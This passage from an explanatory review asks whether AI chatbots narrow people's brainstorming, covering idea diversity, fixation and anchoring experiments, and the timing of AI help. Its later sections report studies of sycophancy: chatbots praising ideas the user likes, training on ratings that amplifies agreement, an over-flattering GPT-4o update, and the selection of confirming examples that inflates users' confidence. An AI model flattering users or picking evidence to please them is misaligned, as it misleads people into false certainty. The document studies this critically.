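Most of the difference was already present in the first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered about 14 of the 28 categories on average, while those from ten GPT-4o sessions covered about 9. After that, a single session reached new categories as fast as a single person did, at about one per idea. This is fairly good news for Ana, who would otherwise use her own list, because no session was narrower than a person working alone. Reading the chatbot's list could still narrow what she thinks of next, though.

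The problem persists in newer models. Deng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and found that ten first ideas covered only about four categories. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as GPT-4o. This seems to contradict Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that most later models produced more diverse ideas than the original GPT-4.

The researchers used different models and also prompted them differently. Terwiesch and colleagues had each session write 100 ideas, and a model that has already proposed a desk lamp has to propose something else. When they had GPT-4o write a single idea in each fresh session, its diversity score dropped from 0.68 to 0.45, the lowest in any of their tests. When separate users each ask for a few ideas, their chats are much more like those fresh sessions. Newer models may well write more varied long lists while still giving most users the same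 first suggestion.

### When similarity costs something

Similar ideas are a problem if they tend to succeed or fail together. The earlier calculation of the best idea's expected score assumed that ideas are independent. If the quality of any two ideas instead has a correlation of r, the best of n will score, on average,

m + s × √(1 − r) × cₙ

where m and s are again the average and SD of the ideas' quality, and cₙ depends only on the number of ideas and is 1.54 for ten. The square root is there because correlated ideas share part of their quality. If the shared part is bad, it is bad for all ten, and picking the best one doesn't help.

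The best of ten unrelated ideas (r = 0) is expected to be 1.54 SD above the average, compared with 1.09 SD when r = 0.5. This loss of 0.45 SD is larger than the average gain of 0.27 SD that Holzner and colleagues found for people who do creative work with AI. In this model, a rise in r from 0 to about 0.32 would cancel that gain. More ideas can make up for the correlation, since about 40 ideas with r = 0.5 have the same expected best as ten unrelated ones.

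A cosine of 0.41 measures how similar the ideas' wording is, so it does not mean that their quality is correlated at r = 0.41. Descriptions of two repair vans may be almost identical, yet one van makes money because it parks outside a hospital and the other loses money in a quiet suburb. A repair van and a cycling café sound quite different, but both will fail if few people in town ride bicycles.

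The product ideas show little sign of this kind of harm from similarity. If r had been 0.5 within GPT-4's set, the spread in quality should have been about 30% smaller than for unrelated ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar spread in the students' ideas and GPT-4's, although random differences between raters add to both spreads and could hide a smaller one in GPT-4's ideas. They also found that, on average, the further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less people wanted to buy it. But a rare brilliant idea could still be among those GPT-4 missed.

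Whether anyone loses also depends on who is choosing. A company that wants to back several different products gets less from fifty employees who all consulted the same chatbot, and readers get less from a shelf of similar novels. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while the range of stories shrinks for everyone. Ana has only one decision to make, so she loses nothing when a mechanic two hundred miles away buys the same van, but she could lose a good deal if three other mechanics in her own town follow the same advice and compete for the same commuters.

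### Getting more varied ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways of making LLMs' product ideas more diverse. The scores below are 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more diverse ideas.

| Source of the product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| MBA students, without AI | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, 25 ideas from each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, playing a different student in each session | 0.757 |
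| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), plain request | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with a different design constraint in each session | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, working step by step | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), plain request | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, making existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

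The pooled ideas of four models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable in diversity from the students' ideas. But GPT-4 Turbo's ideas alone were almost as diverse, so pooling may mainly protect people from relying on an unusually repetitive model.

Giving GPT-4o a different character in each session, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised diversity about as much. So did constraints such as "the product must fold flat to fit in an envelope". Putting a random Shakespeare sonnet before the request did very little, so the added variety probably has to be relevant to the task. Asking for bolder ideas backfired, because many of the products ended up with a scent. Raising the temperature, which controls how random an LLM's output is, helped only a little. When Deng and colleagues raised it from 1 to 1.5, GPT-4o produced 97 combinations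 instead of 89, and at 2 it often wrote gibberish.

Letting people choose the problem also worked well. GPT-4o read a student's idea, kept the problem it addressed and proposed different solutions. Similarly, if Ana knows that commuters hate being without their bicycles during a repair, she could ask for ten ways to solve that problem instead of ten business ideas for a mechanic.

In step-by-step prompting, the LLM drafts a short list, revises it to make the ideas bolder and more different from one another, and then writes them up. This helped only a little in the table, but Deng and colleagues found a much larger effect, an increase from 89 combinations to 162. They also found that ordinary characters, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for libraries, gave more variety than famous fitness entrepreneurs (208 combinations against 164). Ordinary characters made each session somewhat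 more repetitive, but step-by-step prompting countered this. Using both produced 264 combinations, more than the 208 that people covered. People did not benefit from following the same steps.

These methods don't always work. In the recycling data, GPT-4's problems were more alike when it played a random character than when it didn't (0.56 against 0.47). In the metaphor experiment, every set an AI wrote by simulating different people was less diverse than every set from real people. Nguyen and colleagues are more optimistic about people who work with an AI. They report that using a mixture of models and having more back-and-forth between person and AI can preserve some of the diversity.

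The simplest remedy is to ask the chatbot for more ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance (1 minus similarity) from each student idea to the closest GPT-4o idea. The average distance was 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas and 0.478 with 1,000. It was still falling at 1,000, but the tenfold increase had reduced it by only about an eighth. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance barely fell.

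Terwiesch et al. and Deng et al. measured only how varied the ideas were when they tested their remedies. Nobody rated whether the night-shift nurse's products were as appealing as the ones GPT-4o proposed by default. A list can become more varied just by including worse ideas, and a longer list gives Ana more of them to sort through.

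## Do a chatbot's suggestions narrow what people consider?

Even if a chatbot's list is as varied as Ana's own, reading it might change what she thinks of next. Experiments show fairly consistently that people build on what an AI shows them. It is much less certain that this leaves them with worse options than they would have found alone, and the effect seems to depend on when they ask the AI for ideas.

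### Anchoring and fixation

Anchoring occurs when a first suggestion or number pulls later judgements towards it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune and asking people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. People's median estimate of the percentage was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

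Fixation means staying close to a previously seen example when asked for something new. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiments, which Jansson and Smith published in 1991. Two groups worked on the same design problem, but only one saw an example solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those from the group that saw the example were more like it.

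Anchoring shifts people's judgement, while fixation limits the ideas they come up with. If a chatbot tells Ana that a bicycle service costs $60, and she charges $65 instead of the $90 she would have guessed, she has anchored on its number. If it suggests a repair van and her next five ideas all involve a van, she is fixated on the van. The experiments below are mostly about fixation.

### From producing ideas to judging them

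A chatbot can write a complete, fluent proposal in seconds, and deciding whether to agree with it is easier than thinking of an alternative. *Exploration vs. fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) argues that because chatbots often produce a finished result right away, users can anchor on it and settle too early. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in three steps. A suggestion catches the writer's attention, the writer keeps it if they broadly agree, and they then adapt it to their own voice and experience but keep its main idea.

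In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (2025), Hou, Wang and colleagues argue that the same change of role could also free people from their own first idea. People get attached to ideas they have worked hard on, and they may let go more readily when an AI can easily draft alternatives. People also get stuck without AI. Hou and colleagues cite research in which expert chess players used a familiar five-step checkmate and overlooked a less familiar three-step one.

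### Evidence that suggestions narrow ideas

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues ran an early test in May 2023 with Midjourney V4, an AI image generator. Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar. Everyone first saw an example, a cute robot with 14 distinctive features. One group then worked without help, a second could search Google Images, and a third could use Midjourney. Two raters counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch.

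The researchers' statistical model implies that people without help repeated about 24% of the features, compared with about 33% for people with Google Images and 35% for people with Midjourney. Midjourney increased fixation only slightly more than an ordinary image search did, and that difference could easily be chance. Much of the effect may come from looking at finished pictures. Midjourney users' sketches were also slightly less original, and there is weak evidence that they were less varied.

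Part of the problem was what participants typed. More than half of their 117 prompts mentioned a robot or a chatbot, and 44% of the images they got back showed humanoid robots much like the example robot. One participant typed "goddess" instead and avoided the robot, but then drew three similar women's faces that closely followed Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". Their score doesn't measure this because it counts only features of that robot.

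Bhat and colleagues studied people writing short essays on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, a model based on GPT-3 suggested how the text might continue. The researchers had made the model favour or criticise social media. In interviews, 19 writers watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Most felt in full control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. But they could not control which ideas the AI raised, and some wrote about topics they had not planned to mention.

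Interviews can't establish cause. People may reconstruct their reasons afterwards, and nobody knows what these 19 would have written without the AI. So the researchers also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions in an earlier experiment, including 462 in which people wrote without AI. People with the AI took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7% sooner, partly because they spent time judging suggestions. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. Even in the text that people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

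Some of that link may run the other way, because the AI's suggestions depended on what the writer had already typed. Stronger evidence is that people with the favourable assistant wrote more about benefits such as global connections, while people with the critical one wrote more about harms such as addiction. Still, a deliberately slanted model should steer people more than an ordinary chatbot would, and Bhat and colleagues describe the work as "not strictly causal".

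In *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model*, people had ten minutes to suggest ways of reducing food waste, and some could click a button to get three short ideas at a time from GPT-3.5. The median participant with access to GPT-3.5 wrote four ideas of their own, compared with five for people working alone. Those who clicked more often wrote fewer. One participant said using the tool was less like brainstorming than "a reading task".

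When people used an LLM, their own ideas did not cover a significantly narrower range of categories than the ideas of people working alone. With the ideas they copied from the LLM included, their lists covered more categories (a median of five, against three). But the experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest narrowing.

People may also stop looking once they have something usable. In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a case study of beginners making music, participants often used what the AI gave them without exploring many alternatives. The study can't show whether they would have explored more without the AI.

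### Evidence that AI reduces fixation

Hou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the early stage of design. They asked 192 students, including 84 design students, to make a poster promoting a rural county in China. The students were randomly assigned to groups that could use an AI image generator while developing ideas, while finishing the poster, during both stages or not at all. Three design professionals rated the work on a seven-point scale.

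The average first-stage draft scored only 1.7 for novelty. Drafts by students who could use AI at that stage scored 0.8 to 1.3 points higher than those by students who never had it, and design students gained about as much as the others. Relevance also improved, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points. After analyzing screen recordings, the researchers also concluded that AI had reduced fixation.

In the second stage, AI still helped students from other subjects, but design students who used it took 57% longer to finish and produced posters that were no more creative. They revised more, apparently because the AI's output did not fit their usual way of working. In a field experiment, professional designers using a newer AI model similarly had more creative ideas early on but worked more slowly later.

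These results may differ from those of Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues because the two experiments measured quite different things. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features that people had copied from one example, while Hou and colleagues asked judges how novel a design was. A poster that closely follows an AI image can still look novel to a judge who has never seen the image. Timing can't explain the difference, because people in both experiments could use AI as soon as they started on ideas. Both experiments also showed everyone examples beforehand.

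Novelty also does not measure how many options someone considered. Most students in the poster experiment took only one design into the second stage. Ana could likewise get a more novel plan from a chatbot than she would have thought of herself, without comparing it with anything else.

The time available probably matters as well. The sketching experiment had a fixed time limit, so time spent on prompts left less for drawing. Students who used AI to develop poster ideas took four to eight minutes longer on a stage that lasted nine minutes on average, which may partly explain their higher scores.

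How the AI offered help could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The writing assistant offered finished sentences without being asked, while people in the food-waste experiment had to request short ideas. Sentences that appear in the middle of a person's own text are harder to ignore. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because none of these experiments gave people the same ideas in both forms.

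### Is it better to think first?

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, randomly assigned 60 people to use GPT-4 from the start or to write at least three ideas of their own first. Participants looked for arguments for a claim, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Those who thought first submitted an average of 5.6 ideas and those who used GPT-4 immediately submitted 3.9, although this difference could be due to chance. The ideas of those who thought first also overlapped less with GPT-4's (0.65 against 0.90 on the researchers' measure). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

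The lower overlap is partly a result of the design, since people who thought first had written at least three ideas before they saw any of GPT-4's. They also spent about two minutes longer on the task. Qin and colleagues did not have the ideas rated for quality or include a group without AI. The experiment therefore shows that thinking first preserves more of a person's own ideas, but not that it leads to better ones.

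In February and March 2026, Huang, Yu and colleagues (*Too Late to Prune*, 2026) had 148 teams of three students in China invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams had 15 minutes to collect ideas, 15 minutes to choose and develop the best ones, and 10 minutes to check their work. Depending on their group, teams could use DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese LLM, at different stages. Four experts who did not know which group each team was in rated the quality of the results.

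| When teams could use DeepSeek | Requests per team | Average creativity rating |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4.39 |
| While choosing and developing ideas | 13.8 | 4.52 |
| While collecting ideas | 14.9 | 4.88 |
| Throughout | 30.0 | 4.87 |

Teams that used DeepSeek while collecting ideas scored 0.62 standard deviations higher than teams that used it only while choosing. The latter scored slightly higher than teams with no access to it, but that difference could be due to chance.

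Early access to DeepSeek displaced teams' own ideas. Teams with early access wrote down only 1.3 of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. But they had about 20 ideas in total, including DeepSeek's, and cut these to fewer than three. Teams that got DeepSeek late had only a few ideas to choose from. They used 29% of their requests to ask for new ones, compared with 11% at the same stage for teams with access throughout, and submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. DeepSeek's late suggestions were also more likely to end up in the final text almost word for word without appearing in the team's chat.

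The researchers explain this with a model of selection. Suppose a team keeps its best k ideas, whose average quality is M, and later adds r new ideas without comparing them with the others. If all ideas have an average quality of m, the average quality of its proposals becomes

(kM + rm) / (k + r)

Adding ideas late can lower the average quality of a team's shortlist, because the late ideas have not been chosen over any others. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and an SD of 1. The best two of four ideas will average 5.66, and the best two of twenty will average 6.64. If a team keeps the best two of four and then adds two unexamined ideas, its shortlist will average (2 × 5.66 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 5.33. The team would have done better to ignore the late ideas, unless the AI also helps it develop the ideas it has.

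That calculation assumes that teams can recognise their best ideas, but the groups studied by Rietzschel and colleagues and by Girotra and colleagues were bad at this. The teams with early access to DeepSeek may have chosen better, but they may also have benefited from having longer to work on its suggestions. Their largest gain over teams without AI was in how fully they had worked out their proposals.

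Early and late access also differed in more than timing. DeepSeek had instructions to produce ideas in the first stage and refine them in the second. And teams knew that the number of proposals would count slightly towards their score, which gave them a reason to keep extra ones.

The two experiments seem to support opposite advice, one favouring waiting and the other early access. But Huang and colleagues point out that both groups in Qin and colleagues' experiment used GPT-4 before choosing. Ana could follow both by writing down her own options, asking a chatbot for more, and then choosing. This seems a sensible reading of the two experiments, though neither tested the whole sequence.

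### When teams ask for help themselves

For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in 2025, in which 54 people worked in teams to list the benefits and risks of a product and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams had a tool based on GPT-4.1 and could decide when to ask it for help. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion, a fairly familiar product, and four discussed a specialised medical system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

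For the companion, teams with AI produced 48% more entries (242 against 163), and raters scored those entries higher on most measures of quality, but not on uniqueness and mostly not on novelty. For the kidney system, the paper reports 22% more entries, but its own counts (138 against 98) give 41%. The difference in AI's effect between the two products is therefore clearer in quality than in quantity. For example, AI raised the average plausibility of proposed safeguards from 3.31 to 3.94 out of 5 for the companion, but only from 3.56 to 3.70 for the kidney system, an increase that could be due to chance.

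This is weak evidence about familiar and specialised products in general. There were only three teams on each side of the comparison for the companion and two on each side for the kidney system, so one unusually good team could change the result. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and may have struggled to tell a good idea about transplants from a merely plausible one. If the pattern holds, Ana should expect more help listing the usual risks of a small business than judging a specialised repair.

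Most teams wanted to come up with their own ideas first, and turned to the AI when they got stuck or were running out of time. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks the AI suggested mostly concerned what the model could or could not do, while people more often raised long-term and system-wide effects. A team that relied on the AI's list alone might have missed these. Because teams chose when to ask, the workshops can't show that asking the AI late works better than asking early.

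### Do AI-written reasons weaken people's judgement?

When Ana compares her options, a chatbot can give her a paragraph of reasons for each. Good reasons could help her notice something she had missed, but they could also replace her own assessment if she only checks whether they sound right.

There are some signs that a chatbot's suggestions narrow what people consider. One writer interviewed by Bhat and colleagues began to believe the AI because its vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic. Two writers said they read the first few suggestions in full but later accepted them without reading to the end of the sentence. In the workshops, one participant said that people who used the AI under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". The late suggestions that teams pasted into their product proposals fit this pattern.

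However, none of this separates the effect of the reasons from the effect of the suggestion itself. To do that, researchers would need to have people assess the same proposals with no AI, with only an AI's verdict, or with its verdict and reasons. The reasons would be weakening people's judgement if those who saw them followed wrong verdicts more often, and helping if they caught more of the mistakes.

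### After people stop using the AI

An AI's ideas can stay in a plan after people lose access to the AI. In the product experiment, teams with early access to DeepSeek had to work without it for the last 25 minutes. About 71% of their final text still matched material from the first stage, including DeepSeek's answers, compared with 22% for teams that never had AI. The experts still rated the early-access teams' proposals well above those of teams without AI.

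Qin and colleagues found that people who used GPT-4 from the start felt less able to be creative after the task than before it. Their average rating fell from 5.1 to 4.6 out of 7, while people who thought before using it showed no significant change. Bhat and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants also shifted the views people held after writing. But these results are based on asking people how they felt or what they believed, and do not show that they went on to consider fewer options.

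The best test would give people who had used AI a new problem to solve without it, preferably days or weeks later, and compare their ideas with those of people who had never used it. None of the experiments described here did this. Huang and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues (2025) in which AI help changed how people later performed without it. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, proposes that different ways of using AI exercise different mental skills. On that view, someone who always starts from a chatbot's list would practice judging ideas much more than producing them. Ru offers this as a theory to test and has no data on it yet.

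## How can a chatbot's agreement make a weak idea look strong?

A chatbot's encouragement can make Ana's plan look better to her without improving it. If she tells the chatbot she is excited about the repair van and it replies with three encouraging facts, she will probably feel surer of the plan. Whether she should feel surer depends on how the chatbot chose those facts.

### Sycophancy and premature validation

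A chatbot is sycophantic when its assessment of an idea depends on whether the user likes it. For example, it might be lukewarm about the van when Ana describes it neutrally, but warm once she adds that she loves the idea. Researchers can test for this by changing only the user's stated view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

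Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026. They compared its feedback on each text with and without a statement from the user. Leaving out ties, the feedback was more positive in 94.7% of cases after "I really like" and in 2.2% after "I really dislike". If the statement made no difference, both figures would be near 50%. When the researchers told the model to put accuracy before agreement, the 94.7% figure fell to 65.2%. They measured how often the feedback became more positive but not by how much, so a slightly warmer opening sentence may have been enough to qualify.

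Researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for other behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. Some researchers study agreement with a user's claims and others study praise for the user as a person, and either can be open or subtle. Tests can therefore contradict each other, and Google's Gemini came out as the most sycophantic model in one test and the least in another. Like most recent researchers, Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in what a model writes and assume nothing about the model's intentions.

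A chatbot can favour the idea Ana already leans towards by choosing which evidence to mention and leaving out alternatives. This is probably a bigger problem for her than open flattery, which she can see. Only 16 of the 70 papers covered this subtler kind of sycophancy about people's opinions and preferences, while 44 covered models that openly gave in to a factual error.

Premature validation is approval that comes too early, before an idea has been tested or compared with alternatives. It can be sincere and even correct. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells Ana that her van will make $900 a month, and would say the same to anyone, whatever they hoped to hear. If she is satisfied and stops looking, she never finds out that a contract with a large employer would have made her $1,500. She loses $600 a month because the approval came early, even though the chatbot did not flatter her.

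A chatbot can also be sycophantic about a plan the user has already tested. Suppose Ana takes the van out for three Saturdays, gets two customers and blames the rain. If the chatbot accepts her explanation only because she believes it, that is sycophancy. Sycophancy and early approval often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the other. Sycophancy is also easier to study, because to measure the harm of early approval, researchers would need to know what else a person would have found if they had kept brainstorming.

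### Why training can produce agreement

To train a chatbot on human preferences, a company has raters compare two answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer raters will prefer, and the company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters even mildly prefer agreement, the reward model can learn that preference, and training can pass it on to the chatbot.

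There is some evidence that raters prefer answers that match the user's views. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and found that such a match was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can amplify a preference for agreement. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns one point more reward than correcting the mistake. After training, the model will agree about 40% of the time if β =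 1 and about 65% of the time if β = 2.

By the same formula, a model becomes less sycophantic if corrections get higher rewards than agreement. To see which case is more common, the researchers took questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief, and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The correcting answers usually scored higher, but the agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

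An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

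Users can also give a more accurate chatbot lower ratings. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with a chatbot. On a five-point scale, people rated their satisfaction about 0.6 points lower with a version told to prioritise accuracy than with the ordinary version. In a separate test, the version told to prioritise accuracy was much better at keeping its correct answers when a simulated user kept objecting (82% against 60%). The researchers can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or a colder tone.

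Ratings are only part of the cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, some from before this kind of training and some from after it. Even the earliest versions shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They mostly kept their correct answers when a user objected, but every version with further training gave them up more often. A model that has only learned to continue text may therefore already lean towards what Ana tells it, and later training may make it give way when she argues.

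### When examples look like evidence

Batista and Griffiths described in February 2026 how a chatbot could mislead even a careful reasoner without stating anything false. The user states a guess, the chatbot supplies examples that fit it, and the user counts them as independent evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite this work as evidence that AI may heighten confirmation bias, people's tendency to interpret new information in favour of what they already believe, but the argument does not assume that people are biased.

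Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. In words, belief in a hypothesis should rise if the evidence was more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. For a plan that is either good or bad, and a sign that might appear in either case, the rule is

P(good | sign) = P(sign | good) × P(good) / P(sign)

P(good) is the belief that the plan is good before seeing the sign, and P(good | sign) is the belief afterwards. P(sign | good) is the chance of seeing the sign if the plan is good, and P(sign) is the overall chance of seeing it, counting both good and bad plans.

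Suppose Ana thinks the van is equally likely to be a good plan or a bad one. A favourable sign, such as a busy repair van in a similar town, appears 80% of the time if the plan is good and 40% of the time if it is bad. After one favourable sign, her belief in the plan should be (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 67%. A second sign raises it to 80% and a third to 89%.

Those figures are right only if the signs are independent and nobody selected them. If a chatbot has described the same busy van in three different ways, Ana has seen one sign and should stop at 67%. If the chatbot picks signs to please her, it will produce three favourable ones whether the plan is good or bad. The chance of seeing them is then 100% in both cases, and the rule gives 0.5 × 1 / 1 = 50%. The signs shouldn't change her estimate, but if she doesn't know how the chatbot picked them, she will still think the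 plan has an 89% chance of being good.

A chatbot can mislead a user by selecting which facts to report, even when every fact is true. Suppose it looks up ten independent facts and reports three favourable ones. It can almost always find three if the plan is good, but it can also find three about 83% of the time if the plan is bad. A user who knew this would end up only 55% confident that the plan is good. But if the chatbot admitted finding no more than two favourable facts in ten, she should be almost certain that the plan is bad.

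Batista and Griffiths argue that a chatbot's agreement makes people more confident in their own guesses but, on average, brings them no closer to the truth. To see how both can happen, suppose many mechanics are considering the same plan, and each starts out 50% sure that it is good. Half of them tell a chatbot that the plan is probably good, and half that it is probably bad. The chatbot then makes up one sign that is typical of each person's guess. Those who guessed "good" get a favourable sign 80% of the time, and those who guessed "bad" get one 40% of the time. The table shows their average belief that the plan is good after one sign, compared with what it would be if the sign came from the world.

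| Where the sign comes from | Those who guessed "good" | Those who guessed "bad" | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot, to fit the guess | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| The world, if the plan is good | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| The world, if the plan is bad | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The chatbot moves each group towards its own guess, and the average stays at 50% whether the plan is good or bad. Real-world evidence moves both groups towards the truth.

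This does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose people state each guess h as often as they believe it, with probability P(h), and the chatbot then produces an example d with probability P(d | h). Across everyone, d appears with probability Σ P(d | h) × P(h), which is P(d), exactly as often as people expected before they asked. The average belief after the examples, adding up over all possible d, is therefore

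Σ P(h | d) × P(d) = P(h)

which is the average belief they started with. The truth appears nowhere in the calculation, so the examples can't bring people closer to it.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People try to discover a hidden rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow. In this version, the rule was that the numbers are even, but someone might guess that they go up by two each time. The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both the guess and the real rule, so it doesn't show which is right. The sequence 14, 2, 8 fits only the real rule, so it shows that the guess is wrong.

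The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups that got their examples in different ways. The chatbot was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. People rated their confidence in each round. The table shows the average change from the first round to the third for the four groups most relevant to the argument.

| Source of the examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
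|---|---|---|
| Random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | -56.8 |
| GPT-5.1, with instructions to disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | -20.6 |
| GPT-5.1, with instructions to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1, unmodified | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People given random examples found the rule five times as often as people using the unmodified chatbot. They also lost a lot of confidence, which was appropriate, since most of them were still wrong. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming examples and fell by 15.8 points with disconfirming ones. With the unmodified chatbot, average confidence rose only slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but those people were even less likely to be right.

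Deliberate counterexamples helped about half as many people as random examples did. This may be because a counterexample shows that a guess is wrong but gives little idea of what is right, while random examples show the full range of what the rule allows.

Batista and Griffiths conclude that the unmodified chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because their test counted the two groups as equivalent if their success rates differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either group's success rate. But the unmodified chatbot clearly helped people less than random examples did. Its behavior may not reflect a tendency to please users, since, as the researchers point out, a model may interpret a stated guess as a request for examples that illustrate it.

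The experiment's biggest gap is that no group worked without a chatbot. People who test their own guesses also tend to look for confirmation, so they might have found the rule just as rarely on their own. The results show that better examples would have helped, but not that GPT-5.1 left people worse off than they would have been without a chatbot.

Dropout rates also differed between groups, which weakens the comparison because the people who stayed with the random examples may have been more patient or better at puzzles. But dropout is unlikely to explain the largest difference. Even if everyone who left the random-example group would have failed, 80% of the group would have had to leave to bring its real success rate down to 5.9%.

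Finding a number rule is also very different from making a plan. The puzzle has one right answer, and people had little information besides the examples. Ana knows her town and her trade, and she can ask the chatbot what might go wrong. She can also take the van out on a Saturday to get evidence the chatbot didn't select. The experiment is better evidence that selected examples can mislead people than of how often this happens in real planning.

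### Do people allow for flattery?

The argument depends on people taking a chatbot's examples at face value. If Ana suspected the chatbot would encourage any plan, she could discount its encouragement, and three favourable signs would barely raise her confidence in her plan.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how much it helps users to be suspicious of a chatbot. A perfectly rational user starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true, then talks with a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one fact, chosen either impartially or because it best supports the user's opinion. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false.

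Users almost never became certain of something false when the chatbot was impartial. When it always flattered and could invent facts, half of the unsuspecting users did. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, because they could work out from its answers how far to trust it. They could detect heavy flattery, but moderate flattery still misled some of them. A chatbot that selected true facts misled them more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

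The results show that knowing about sycophancy is not a complete defence against it. They do not predict how often real people go wrong, because the simulated users never look anything up elsewhere.

Real people may be less suspicious than the simulated ones. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people talked briefly with chatbots about divisive political issues. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, with Claude and Gemini added in the last of three experiments. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. One-sided facts made them more certain of their views, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths's argument that the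 choice of examples misleads people, even without praise.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann note that only models made especially sycophantic or disagreeable affected attitudes in those experiments, while standard models had no effect. In their own experiment, an ordinary chatbot raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but people seemed on average to allow for this when choosing.

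## Do agreeable chatbots push people towards what they already wanted to do?

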